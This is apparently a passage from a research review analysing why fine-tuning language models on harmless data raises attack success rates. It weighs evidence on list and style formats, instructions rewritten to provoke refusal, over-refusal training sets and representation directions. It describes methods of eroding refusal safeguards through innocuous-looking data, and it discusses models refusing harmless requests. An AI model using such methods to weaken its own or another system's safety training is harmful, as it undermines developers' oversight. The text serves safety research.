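Random lists did three times as much damage as random examples, but much less than the lists the scoring methods found. He and colleagues conclude that their methods also picked up other harmful characteristics. A simpler explanation is that many of the random "lists" did not look like lists. One answer is a string of words separated by commas, and another is a sentence naming five states in the American Midwest. The random lists were chosen by the wording of the instruction, so they test the effect of asking for several items, which is not quite the same as the effect of a numbered layout.

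The maths examples were, if anything, further from harmful content. One asks for the largest of five numbers, and the answer is "The maximum value is 25." The paper warns that the damage varied with the particular questions chosen. It also varied within GSM8K, where ASR was 19.4% after training on the 100 problems that scored lowest by gradient, 41.0% after 100 random problems and 53.4% after the 100 that scored highest. The model solved 19% to 21% of maths test problems after training on any of the three sets. Since every example was a school maths problem, neither the subject nor the broad type of task explains the difference in ASR.

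The rewriting test is the strongest evidence against a pure content explanation, because it changed the format of the answers but kept the instructions and information the same. The ASR rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. The paper calls this a doubling, but its own figures show that the rate more than quadrupled. Some of the changes were tiny. In one case, the researchers only put "1." in front of an essay on the importance of voting. In another, they inserted numbers into a sentence naming the members of the United Nations.

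Any borderline entry would have been in both versions, so if a few such entries had caused the damage, the two versions should have done about the same amount. The gap of 42.5 points is also several times the variation between runs. Comparing lists or maths with random examples gives weaker evidence, because the two groups differ in subject as well as format.

The test shows that a change of format can weaken safety, but it used only one model and does not rule out borderline content as an additional cause. An essay that begins with "1." and has no second point is also odd, so the effect may come from unfamiliar text and have little to do with lists. Putting a neutral word such as "Answer" in front of the same 100 answers would help separate these two explanations.

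### The first words of an answer

He et al. conjecture that format matters because it changes how a response begins. A refusal usually opens with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but", and other research suggests that current safety training works mainly on the first few tokens of a response. Each token a model writes depends on those before it. If fine-tuning makes the model likely to begin with "1.", it has skipped the usual opening of a refusal, and the most natural continuation is a first step. The fine-tuned models did answer many AdvBench requests with numbered steps.

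The gradients give the conjecture some support. On a scale from −1 to 1, the gradients of list examples had an average similarity of 0.05 to those of harmful examples, compared with 0.01 for GSM8K problems and −0.04 for random examples. These values are small, but their order matches the idea that lists push the model in a harmful direction.

In *DataShield*, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern using a different method. They measured how fine-tuning changed models' next-token probabilities in responses to harmful requests. Training on the riskiest examples changed these probabilities most at the start of the response, while training on the safest examples changed them very little.

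The conjecture is less convincing for maths. "The maximum value is 25" opens like any other sentence, and random Alpaca answers also begin without refusing, yet the Alpaca answers did far less damage than the maths ones. Uniformity could be part of the explanation, because answers that begin in much the same way all push the model in one direction, while the effects of varied answers may partly cancel out.

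Using the gradient selection as support is also partly circular. It scored only the first ten tokens of each answer, so it was bound to favour examples with distinctive openings. But the representation method, which uses the last token, selected even more lists, so this bias cannot be the only reason lists were selected.

### A larger test of style

Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, varied format more systematically and on a newer model. They took 1,000 instructions from a cleaned version of Alpaca and reduced each to its basic intent. They then made versions that asked for a list or a poem, with the style request before or after the intent. GPT-4o wrote an answer to each version. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each set and tested it on 2,134 harmful requests reworded in the same styles.

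Every set raised the attack success rate. The list versions raised it most overall, even on harmful requests that did not ask for a list, and the original instructions, which mixed styles, raised it least. For both lists and poems, the rate rose most when the harmful request used the same style as the training data. Replacing some of the styled examples with plain ones greatly reduced this effect.

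These results support the earlier finding about lists, but they also suggest a different mechanism: the model may learn to associate a style of request with compliance, which would make it more likely to answer harmful requests in that style. Xiao and colleagues tested a remedy that fits this explanation, adding a few refusals to the training data. Training on 10,000 requests for poems raised the model's ASR on harmful requests for poems by 39.4 points. When 50 refusals in the same style were added, ASR fell by 1.5 points instead, but with refusals in a mixture of styles it still rose by 16.6 points.

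The researchers repeated the main experiment with three models and six styles, using 10,000 examples of each style. The table shows the percentage-point change in attack success rate (ASR) on harmful requests in the same style as the training data.

| Training style | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +26.9 | +28.0 | +7.5 |
| Poem | +29.1 | +39.4 | +28.2 |
| News story | +39.7 | +34.2 | +1.6 |
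| Legal document | +70.5 | +56.7 | +43.7 |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 | +13.2 | +16.0 |
| Code | +11.4 | +36.0 | +2.9 |

Formats other than lists are also risky. Legal documents had the largest effect on all three models, while lists ranked in the lower half for each of the Llama and Qwen models. Effects also varied widely between models. Training on news stories raised the ASR by almost 40 points for one model and by less than 2 for another.

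This experiment controls content less tightly than the rewriting test. GPT-4o wrote a new answer for each style, so the information could change even though the intent stayed the same. A poem about healthy eating probably contains less advice than a list. Still, all the versions came from the same ordinary instructions, so varying amounts of borderline material are unlikely to explain such large effects.

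A model trained on lists may look worse on AdvBench than it would on harmful requests in other forms, because many AdvBench requests ask for tutorials, plans or step-by-step instructions, which suit a numbered answer. Xiao and colleagues found that 32 of 36 models complied more often with harmful requests from seven such benchmarks when the requests kept their original wording than when they were reduced to their bare intent.

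### Retests on newer models

The most obvious objection to the 2024 result is that Llama 2 is an old model. The examples that He and colleagues selected with it also did more damage than random examples on three other models, though all three date from the same period. The 100 Alpaca examples chosen by representation led to an ASR of 71.8% for Llama 2 13B, 57.0% for Llama 3 8B and 49.3% for Gemma 7B, compared with 28.8%, 25.9% and 34.2% for random examples. The gap between selected and random examples shrank from 58 points on the original model to 15 on Gemma.

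Wang and colleagues later fine-tuned three newer models on the 100 selected Alpaca examples as a comparison for their own dataset. The table shows average harmfulness scores after training on ordinary Alpaca-Cleaned data and after training on the selected examples. SorryBench is another set of harmful requests.

| Model | AdvBench | HarmBench | SorryBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.04 → 1.20 | 1.68 → 1.57 | 1.50 → 1.60 |
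| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.13 → 1.59 | 1.69 → 2.24 | 1.36 → 1.88 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.00 → 1.04 | 1.12 → 1.24 | 1.08 → 1.19 |

The selected examples did more damage than random ones in eight of the nine comparisons, but usually not much more. On Llama 2, they had raised the AdvBench score to about 4, compared with 1.6 for random examples. The judge models differ, so the exact scores are not comparable, but the judges alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Llama 3.1 was the most affected of the newer models, with a score of 1.59, equivalent to about 15% of its responses being fully harmful and the rest being clear refusals.

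Maths did little damage to safety in the same paper. After fine-tuning on 1,000 GSM8K problems, the smaller Llama model had a keyword ASR of 3% and a score of 1.06 on AdvBench, about the same as after ordinary Alpaca data. However, school maths did damage safety in the 2024 tests and in *Unforgotten Safety*.

Better safety training may be one reason for the smaller effect, but the fine-tuning method also differed. Wang and colleagues used LoRA to adapt only some parts of the model, while He and colleagues updated all of the model's weights. Llama 3.1 8B is also closely related to Llama 3 8B, on which the selected examples led to an ASR of 57.0%, so the model's age alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Running both kinds of fine-tuning on the same model would show how much each factor contributes.

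The comparison with ordinary data is also flawed, because repetition may account for some of the small extra damage from the selected examples. Each run lasted 300 updates of four examples, so the model trained on each of the 100 selected examples about twelve times. If the ordinary dataset had the paper's standard 1,000 examples, the model would have trained on each only about once.

### Whether the ranking holds up

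Two other teams tested the scoring methods on larger sets while developing competing methods. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, ranked examples from riskiest to safest and fine-tuned a separate model on each of five groups of 1,000. If a ranking works, the ASR should fall steadily from the first group to the last. For the two methods from 2024, it fell steadily in only one of twelve cases, and in five cases the riskiest group produced a lower ASR than the safest.

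Zhang and colleagues got a better result from the gradient method. The 1,000 examples it ranked riskiest did more damage than the 1,000 it ranked safest in all 18 comparisons. The table shows both papers' attack success rates (ASR) for Alpaca examples ranked by gradient.

| Paper | Model | Riskiest 1,000 | Safest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1% | 26.7% |
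| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 2.4% | 5.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 51.3% | 30.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5% | 4.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 37.3% | 12.3% |

The papers used different harmful requests and training settings, so it is hard to say why they disagree. The first row is the most striking because it concerns the model on which the gradient method had worked so well. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained with LoRA, which may have weakened the effect but cannot fully explain the failure, because a different 1,000 Alpaca examples, chosen by their own method, raised Llama 2's ASR to 39.3% under the same settings. A ranking that finds the worst 100 examples may be poor at finding the worst 1,000.

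These results weaken the argument from the selected examples more than the argument from format. The rewriting test used random examples rather than ranked ones, so its result would hold even if the scoring methods were useless. None of these papers repeats that exact test on a newer model, although the experiments with list and poem requests come close.

### Short sums and long opinions

Studies also disagree about what a typical damaging example looks like. The Dolly examples that Zhang and colleagues rated riskiest were mostly long and open-ended, while the safest included closed questions such as whether cats have wings. By that standard, most of Alpaca's arithmetic examples should be safe, because they are closed questions with very short answers.

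The disagreement is smaller for lists than for maths. Brainstorming questions, which were common among the riskiest Dolly examples, often produce lists. One of the high-risk answers that Zhang and colleagues print, about quick ways to lose all your money, contains a numbered list. An example can be both long and formatted as a list, and neither paper separates the two properties.

The scoring methods also use different parts of an answer. He and colleagues score only the first ten tokens, so later text has no direct effect on an answer's rank. Zhang and colleagues average over the whole answer and argue that the important signals often come later. Each method could be finding truly damaging examples that the other misses.

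Gradient methods can also favour short answers when the gradients are not scaled. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe this as a known bias of two earlier methods, from He and colleagues and Guan and colleagues, and they found it in their own method when they left out the scaling step. Examples with short answers then tended to score higher but did not always do more damage. On Dolly, removing the step reduced the gap in Qwen3 8B's ASR between the riskiest and safest groups from 69 points to 13. The typical length of a "high-risk" example can therefore depend on how a study scales its gradients as well as on what harms the model.

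## The case that the model's own refusals identify the risky examples

Wang and colleagues identify risky examples by how the model responds to them before training. They consider an example risky if the model would have refused the instruction and the dataset gives an answer for it to imitate. Training then replaces a refusal with compliance, and the model may carry this change over to harmful requests, even if the example itself is harmless. To apply this test, a researcher has to know which model will train on the data, which isn't necessary for measuring a text's subject, layout or length.

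On this view, openly harmful training data works in the same way. Llama 3.1 8B refused 98% of the instructions in one harmful dataset before training on it and 1% afterwards. Training a model to answer a harmless instruction that it refuses requires the same change. *EVOREFUSE* (2025), a study of needless refusals, prints pairs of questions that differ by a word or two. A model refused to say how to "overpower someone with spiciness in a dish", but it answered when "impress" replaced "overpower". A training entry that answered the first question with advice about chillies would teach the model to comply where it had refused.

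On this view, borderline content matters only if the model being fine-tuned would refuse it. A model that already answers questions about how much of a painkiller is dangerous for a toddler has no refusal to unlearn, but a more cautious model does. The same dataset could therefore be safe for one model and risky for another.

### Why answering one request might weaken refusal of others

A simplified model shows how the effect could spread. Suppose that the probability *q* of refusing a request *x* depends on a general tendency to refuse, *b*, which applies to every request, and on how alarming this particular request looks, *h*(*x*):

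$$q(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+h(x))}}$$

Training the model to answer *x* reduces the loss −log(1 − *q*(*x*)), where *q*(*x*) is the probability that the model would have refused. The derivative of this loss with respect to *b*, the model's general tendency to refuse, is *q*(*x*), so each update lowers *b* in proportion to that probability. An instruction that the model refuses 88% of the time lowers *b* about 15 times as much as one that it refuses 6% of the time. A lower *b* makes refusal less likely for all requests, including harmful ones.

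The model can also fit the example by lowering *h*(*x*). If the refused examples share an obvious feature, the model can learn to treat that feature as harmless and leave *b* almost unchanged. On this theory, training does damage when the examples provoke refusal and share no such feature. Real models have no single number *b*, but Wang and colleagues tested both conditions.

### Four versions of the same examples

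The researchers took 100 entries from Alpaca-Cleaned and wrote four versions of each instruction, each of which Llama 3.1 8B was more likely to refuse than the last. They kept the original harmless answer with every version. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each version for 250 updates, with the same settings, and measured each copy's harmfulness score on AdvBench.

| Training data | Refused before training | Harmfulness score after training |
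|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | not reported | 1.00 |
| Version 1 | 6% | 1.07 |
| Version 2 | 18% | 1.62 |
| Version 3 | 49% | 1.72 |
| Version 4 | 88% | 2.03 |

The untrained model scored 1.01. The score rose with the refusal rate at every step. Since the answers were identical, neither their content nor their format can explain the differences. This is better evidence than comparing two datasets that differ in subject, length and layout.

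However, the experiment is small. Each score comes from one training run with one random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown. Four scores in random order would match the order of the refusal rates one time in 24. The increases are also uneven. Between the second and third versions, the refusal rate nearly tripled, but the score rose by only 0.10. Even the most damaging version scored only 2.03, which means that at most 26% of the responses received the top rating and the model was far from fully compliant.

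The rewriting may also have changed more about the instructions than whether the model refuses them. Some of the rewritten instructions printed in the paper are clumsy or vague and fit their answers less well than the originals did. One is a request for a review of a recently released space disaster film, and the answer reviews *The Martian*. Training on loosely matched pairs might teach a model to pay less attention to the content of a request, which could also weaken refusal.

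A control experiment on a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, addresses part of this worry. Training on the original instructions gave an ASR of 4% and a harmfulness score of 1.04. Training on plain paraphrases gave 16% and 1.27, so paraphrasing did some damage by itself, but training on instructions rewritten to provoke refusal gave 94% and 2.47. A closer control would use paraphrases that the model does not refuse but that are as clumsy and as far from their answers as the refusal-provoking ones.

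The 94% comes from a keyword count and overstates the harm. With an average score of 2.47, at most 37% of the responses could have received the top rating, and some of those ratings look too high. In one case, the request was for a fake news story meant to cause panic. The model wrote a mostly sober article about global warming with a wrong temperature figure, and the judge still gave it a 5.

The same kind of data raised harmfulness in all three models the researchers tested. On AdvBench, the scores were 2.56 for Llama 3.2 3B, 2.82 for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.08 for Qwen3 4B, while ordinary Alpaca-Cleaned data left all three close to 1. Openly harmful data gave scores between 4.59 and 4.74. The model had refused 88% of the instructions in the fourth matched version, which led to a score of 2.03, and 98% of those in the harmful dataset, which led to a score of 4.64. The datasets differ in size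 and other ways, but the gap suggests that the content of the answers still matters a great deal.

Wang and colleagues also looked for a common effect on the model's weights by comparing the changes after 25 updates on two harmful datasets with those from the refused instructions and from the originals. On a scale from −1 to 1, the changes from the refused instructions had similarities of 0.14 and 0.30 to the harmful ones, compared with 0.11 and 0.29 for the originals. The gaps were larger among the 5% of weights where the two harmless runs differed most (0.13 against 0.04, and 0.23 against 0.20). These results are compatible with a shared mechanism for compliance, but the differences are too small to show one.

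### When the model can learn a narrow exception

A high refusal rate was not enough to cause damage. In a separate set of nine runs on Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues varied how often the model refused the training instructions and whether a surface cue marked them out. Before training, the model refused 94% of the instructions in one dataset and 91% in another. The ASR after training was 5% for the first dataset, which had a cue that the model could easily learn to discount, and 69% for the second, which had no such cue. The model refused every instruction in another dataset with an easy cue, yet the ASR after training was only 17%.

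Across all nine runs, the refusal rate and the later attack success rate (ASR) were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.10). But among the three runs without an easy cue, the ASR rose from 11% to 32% to 69% as the refusal rate rose from 33% to 43% to 91%. The researchers used one seed per run and warn against reading much into small differences, but the gap between 11% and 69% is hard to dismiss.

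This second condition makes the theory harder to apply to a real dataset. Wang and colleagues cannot measure in advance whether a dataset offers a narrow exception, and the one measure they tried could not distinguish between their own experimental conditions. If a set of refused examples does no damage, a defender of the theory can always suppose that the model found a cue. Until someone can identify such cues before training, the theory will be more useful for explaining results than for predicting them.

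Needless refusals in ordinary use often depend on cues of this kind. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes how safety training links refusal both to the harmful wording in harmful requests and to harmless wording that happens to occur in them. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) traces part of the problem to stock refusal phrases in safety-training data, which encourage models to rely on superficial cues. If a model refuses to explain how to kill a mosquito because of the word "kill", one answered example might teach it only that the word is acceptable when the victim is an insect. Naturally occurring borderline entries could therefore do less damage than the artificial ones. But a large dataset contains many different alarming words in many positions, so no single exception would cover them all.

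### Replacing the answers with refusals

If the damage comes from training the model to answer what it used to refuse, pairing the same instructions with refusals should prevent it. Wang and colleagues ran two versions of this control on Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,000 rewritten instructions. One version used the same refusal sentence for every target, and the other used 154 different refusals.

| Target of training | ASR on AdvBench | Harmfulness score | Refusal of 200 ordinary instructions |
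|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 1.01 | 3.0% |
| Original answers | 94% | 2.82 | 3.5% |
| One fixed refusal | 0% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 154 different refusals | 0% | 1.00 | 66.5% |

The last column shows that the control failed. A model that refuses everything will refuse harmful requests whether or not the theory is right, so the first three columns don't confirm it. The researchers report the control as unresolved and suggest repeating it with a different refusal for every instruction, or mixing in ordinary answers so that the model keeps answering harmless requests.

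The second row does count against another explanation, that the model had simply broken down. After training on the original answers, it refused ordinary instructions about as often as before, and its 200 responses to them were all distinct.

### Refusals in real datasets

In these experiments, the researchers altered the instructions to provoke refusal. Alpaca and Dolly contain instructions as their makers wrote them, and the available measurements suggest that refusals are rare there.

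Llama 3.1 8B had refused only 2 of the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues selected, yet training on them raised its harmfulness score on AdvBench to 1.59. The score was far lower, 1.07, after training on the matched version that the model refused 6% of the time, and about the same, 1.62, after training on the version it refused 18% of the time. All three sets contain 100 examples, and the runs were of similar length (300 updates for the selected examples and 250 for the others). The model had almost no open refusal of the selected examples to unlearn, so something else must account for their effect.

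The identity-role set points the other way. The model refused 8% of the set's instructions, but training on it gave a score of 1.00. The narrow-exception condition could explain this, because every example has a conspicuous system prompt that the model can treat as a special case. The condition does not explain the selected Alpaca examples, which did more damage than their refusal rate predicts.

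One reply is that an instruction can make refusal more likely without the model actually refusing. Wang and colleagues examined 658 of their rewritten instructions that the model had not openly refused. In 99.7% of cases, a stock refusal sentence was more probable than it had been for the original instruction. Perhaps the selected Alpaca examples also have a raised probability of refusal that a count of refusals misses, though this seems unlikely for simple lists of ways to save money. Measuring it would be easy because it requires no further training, but the paper reports the figure only for its own rewritten instructions.

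The share of refused examples also matters. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on sets of 1,000 examples, varying the proportion of rewritten instructions and filling the rest with ordinary Alpaca-Cleaned entries.

| Share of rewritten instructions | ASR | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1.33 |
| 30% | 15% | 1.42 |
| 50% | 15% | 1.40 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.48 |
| 90% | 72% | 2.27 |
| 100% | 94% | 2.47 |

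At a share of 0%, the ASR was 4% and the score 1.04. A share of 10% therefore had an effect, but most of the rise came above 70%. If a few hidden examples caused most of the damage in an otherwise harmless dataset, most of the rise should have come at low shares. Even the low shares in the table probably exceed what Alpaca contains, since Llama 3.1 8B openly refused about a third of its own set of rewritten instructions and 3.0% of a sample of ordinary ones.

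However, the number of refused examples may matter more than their share. When the researchers kept all 1,000 rewritten instructions and added 2,000 school maths problems, the ASR was still 56%. When they added 2,000 dialogues with summaries instead, it was 96%. Rewritten instructions made up a third of both mixtures, but the ASR was far above the 15% in the table for a 30% share, which corresponds to only 300 rewritten instructions. Ordinary Alpaca entries may also counteract the effect better than maths or dialogue, because they look more like the rewritten ones.

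This leaves a possible role for refused examples in large datasets. If a model refused 3% of Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, that would be about 1,560 entries, more than in any of these experiments. But ordinary entries would outnumber them by roughly 32 to one, compared with at most nine to one in the paper, in the set with 10% rewritten instructions. Someone could settle the matter by running the model on all of Alpaca, removing every entry it refuses, and comparing the result with that of removing the same number of entries at random.

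### Data that teach a model not to refuse needlessly

Developers already train models to answer requests that sound dangerous but are not, in order to reduce over-refusal, which is when models turn down harmless requests. Under this theory, examples of this kind are risky. If the theory holds in practice, training on them should make models more willing to answer harmful requests, unless something else in the data prevents it.

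Most well-known collections in this field are tests, with no answers to train on. XSTest has 250 safe prompts with words or topics that suggest harm. *OR-Bench* (2024) has 80,000 prompts that models tend to refuse needlessly, including a harder subset of 1,000. It also has 600 toxic prompts to check that models still refuse what they should.

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also provides answers to its 15,000 training prompts, which look harmful but are benign. At least one model in a pool refused each prompt. The researchers added 1,300 of these examples to 12,000 from Tulu 3 and trained five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used four sets of harmful requests to compare each model with one trained on Tulu 3 data alone. Safety improved in 13 of the 20 comparisons, stayed the same in 5 and fell by at most one percentage point in 2. For Llama 3 8B, the share of useful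 responses to the harmful-looking but benign test prompts rose from 57% to 99%.

The experiment differs from the theory's conditions in two ways, which may explain why the prediction appears to fail so clearly. First, the researchers started from base models, which had not yet learned to refuse, so training had no refusals to overturn. Second, the answers discuss which readings of a question are safe and which are not, so they teach caution along with compliance, unlike ordinary Alpaca answers.

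In a second comparison in the same paper, training on alarming but harmless questions made Llama 3 8B much safer when the answers reasoned about safety. The model responded safely to only 17% of AdvBench requests after training on reasoning examples with no added safety material, but to all of them when the mixture included *FalseReject* examples written in a reasoning format.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, started from two Llama models that had already learned to refuse. They trained one copy of each model on disguised harmful requests paired with safe responses. They trained a second copy on the same examples, alternating them with an equal number of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, each paired with a helpful response. The WildJailbreak collection contains both kinds of prompt.

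| Model | Training data | ASR on WildJailbreak | Refusal of harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 11.5% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Safe responses to harmful requests | 2.1% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | As above, plus answered lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe responses to harmful requests | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | As above, plus answered lookalikes | 3.4% | 66.2% |

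Adding the lookalikes raised the ASR by 3.0 and 2.3 points. When the researchers chose the harmful requests at random instead of using those that most often succeeded against the model, the increases were 4.8 and 5.9 points. All four mixtures still left the models safer on this test than before training. The paper makes the same claim for its other two tests, but its table shows an exception on WildGuardMix, where the 8B model's ASR rose from 3.2% before training to 4.4% after training on the mixture with randomly chosen requests.

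The theory would predict a small rise like this. Gupta and colleagues took the helpful answers from the model's own responses, and the rise might have been larger if the answers had come from elsewhere. They kept a prompt if the model answered it in at least one of four attempts, and the model refused only 17.5% of the attempts to begin with, so training mostly reinforced what it already did. The paper includes no run on the lookalikes alone, so it cannot show how much the safe responses to harmful requests limited the damage.

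*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in an attempt to make Qwen3 8B refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda while still answering factual questions about the same subjects. Training on refusals alone raised the model's refusal rate on the unwanted political requests from 9.5% to 84.8%, but it also raised needless refusals on XSTest from 2% to 74%.

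The researchers then added pairs of prompts on the same subject, one to refuse and one to answer. On 1,539 new pairs, refusal of the harmless prompts fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusal of the harmful ones fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%, so the model had learned to distinguish the two fairly well. The training method helped because, on harmless prompts, it kept the model close to its original behaviour, which included few needless refusals. López-Ávila and colleagues caution that their datasets are not perfectly matched.

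Two other methods give results in the same range. *Just Enough Shifts* (2025) trained models on a mixture of harmful, benign and seemingly harmful prompts, and reports more compliance with safe requests and no loss of safety. In *EVOREFUSE*, training on preferences between pairs of responses reduced needless refusals by 46%, while safety fell by 4.8%. Preference training may be riskier than imitation because it can directly lower the probability of a refusal.

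These studies show that a model can learn to answer alarming but harmless requests while losing at most a few points of safety, provided that its training also includes refusals or careful discussion of risk. They do not establish what happens when training includes neither. None of the results described here compare an aligned model fine-tuned only on natural alarming prompts and plain answers with a model trained on the same number of ordinary prompts. This gap matters for Alpaca and Dolly because researchers usually remove refusals from these datasets before training.

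### Resemblance to the original safety training

A looser version of the idea compares the new data with the examples that taught the model to refuse. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, proposed that safety is most fragile when the two are similar. Companies rarely publish their safety-training data, so the researchers did the safety training themselves. They trained base versions of Llama 2 on instruction-following data plus either 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples from a pool of about 7,700.

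They chose safety examples that were most similar to the later fine-tuning data, least similar to it, or picked at random. They measured similarity using the activations of a model without safety training. They then fine-tuned each model on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries. The table gives the share of harmful test requests that led to unsafe output.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Safety examples | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
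|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 5,000 | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 1,000 | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | SAMSum | 5,000 | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | SAMSum | 1,000 | 55.0% | 48.7% | 47.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | Alpaca | 5,000 | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | Alpaca | 1,000 | 56.0% | 59.3% | 50.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | SAMSum | 5,000 | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |
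| Llama 2 13B | SAMSum | 1,000 | 85.7% | 80.0% | 77.0% |

The most similar safety examples gave worse results than the least similar in all eight rows, by 3 to 10 points. In three rows, though, random examples gave the worst results, which would not happen if results worsened steadily with similarity. The pattern also reversed in one case where the researchers fine-tuned on openly harmful data.

Part of the difference for the 13B model existed before fine-tuning. Its unsafe output rate at that point averaged 16.7% with the 5,000 most similar safety examples and 10.3% with the 5,000 least similar. The 7B models started with nearly equal rates, so their gaps of 3 to 7 points are better evidence. The amount of safety training had a larger effect than similarity. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the 7B model's rate was 55.3% with no safety examples and 32.3% with the full pool, lower than with any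 smaller selection.

Hsiung and colleagues attribute the effect to narrow safety data. If a model has learned to refuse only a certain kind of request, later training on answers to similar requests overrides what it learned. This fits the refusal account, since instructions that resemble the safety examples are probably the ones a model sometimes refuses. But the researchers did not count refusals, and their measure compares whole examples, including the form of the answers, so two examples can be similar because both answers are lists.

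Their preliminary experiment suggests that the form of the examples matters. They sorted Alpaca into 20 groups by similarity and drew 100 random examples from a group of list questions. Training Llama-2-7b-Chat on these did more damage than training it on the 100 examples most similar to harmful ones. Uniform examples may therefore be risky even if they are not near the refusal boundary.

### Closeness to harmful speech

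Two recordings can be alike in their words or in their sound, so models that accept spoken questions can be used to test what "close to harmful" means. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three such models on harmless spoken questions and answers. They ranked the recordings by their distance from a set of harmful requests and trained on the closest 25%, the farthest 25%, or a random 25%. The table gives the share of spoken AdvBench requests that the models answered harmfully.

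| Model | Before | Random | Closest in meaning | Closest in sound | Farthest in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 5.4% | 87.1% | 34.6% | 3.3% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.9% | 20.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 5.2% | 9.4% | 23.5% | 5.2% |

For Kimi-Audio, closeness in meaning made a very large difference. The effect was much smaller on a second set of harmful requests, with 26.3% for the closest recordings and 12.8% for random ones. The effect also shrank quickly as the researchers included more data. With the closest 75% of recordings, the rate on AdvBench was 16.9%, lower than the 32.7% for a random 75%. Two selections of that size must share at least half of the recordings, so this reversal suggests a good deal of random variation.

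Which kind of closeness mattered depended on the model. Recordings that sounded like the harmful ones did the most damage to Qwen2.5-Omni in this table but made Audio Flamingo 3 safer. Roh and colleagues attribute this to how each model converts sound into input for its language model, since some designs discard details of the voice and others preserve them. However, a machine voice read all the harmful requests, so recordings that are close in sound may simply be those that resemble that voice.

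Training on the farthest recordings left two of the models slightly safer than before. The results for Qwen2.5-Omni are doubtful because its figures for the recordings farthest in meaning are identical to those for the random recordings on both test sets, and some of its figures for the recordings farthest in sound are the same on two tests. This suggests copying errors.

The study measures how close the harmless recordings are to harmful content, and nobody checked whether the models refused those recordings before training. Roh and colleagues could not tell the closest recordings from random ones by inspection, so a person would not recognise them as borderline. Like the similar method He and colleagues used on text, the method can find damaging examples but does not show what makes them damaging.

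The researchers also trained two of the models on written transcripts of the same questions. For Audio Flamingo 3, training on the 25% of examples closest in meaning raised the rate of harmful answers from 7.7% to 20.2% as speech and lowered it to 2.1% as text. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the same selection led to more harmful answers as text (16.4%) than as speech (9.4%). The examples had the same words in both forms, so their content alone cannot have determined the outcome.

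## The case that fine-tuning erodes safety whatever the content

In the fourth explanation, the content of the data is secondary. Researchers usually remove refusals from instruction datasets, so a model fine-tuned on them is trained only to answer. This makes it more likely to comply with requests in general, including harmful ones. The size of the effect depends on training settings such as the learning rate and the number of updates.

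On this view, fine-tuning would erode safety even without hidden harmful entries, lists or needlessly refused questions, though these could add to the damage. If this is right, data with no sensitive material should erode safety, and careful training settings should limit the damage from any ordinary dataset.

### Recognising harm and complying anyway

A fine-tuned model might answer a harmful request because it no longer detects the harm, or because its tendency to answer has increased. Zhang and colleagues tried to tell these apart by looking for two directions in the activations of Llama 3 8B. A direction is a particular pattern of change across all the activations in a layer.

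For the first direction, they ran 100 harmful prompts and 100 Alpaca prompts through the model and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt. They then subtracted the harmful average from the harmless average. For the second, they paired the same prompts with compliant answers and with refusals, and subtracted the average for the refusals. In any one layer, the directions are

$$u=\bar h_{\text{harmless prompts}}-\bar h_{\text{harmful prompts}},\qquad v=\bar h_{\text{compliant answers}}-\bar h_{\text{refusals}}$$

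where each barred term is an average of activations. A prompt scores higher on *u* if its activations resemble those of harmless prompts, and higher on *v* if they resemble those of compliance.

The researchers tested the directions on all four combinations of harmful or harmless prompts and compliant or refusing answers. The first direction separated harmful from harmless prompts regardless of the answer, and the second separated compliant from refusing answers regardless of the prompt. In the middle layers, the two directions had a cosine similarity close to 0, so a model's score on one can change without affecting its score on the other.

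Zhang and colleagues then ran the harmful requests of DirectHarm4 through the model before and after benign fine-tuning, and measured both scores at the last token of each request. The score on *u* rose very slightly and stayed near zero, while the score on *v* rose much more, starting from the middle layers. Even a slight rise on *u* might mean that harmful requests had begun to look harmless to the model, so the researchers also plotted harmful and harmless prompts together in a simplified map of the activations. The two groups were still clearly separate after fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that the model can still recognise harm but has become more compliant.

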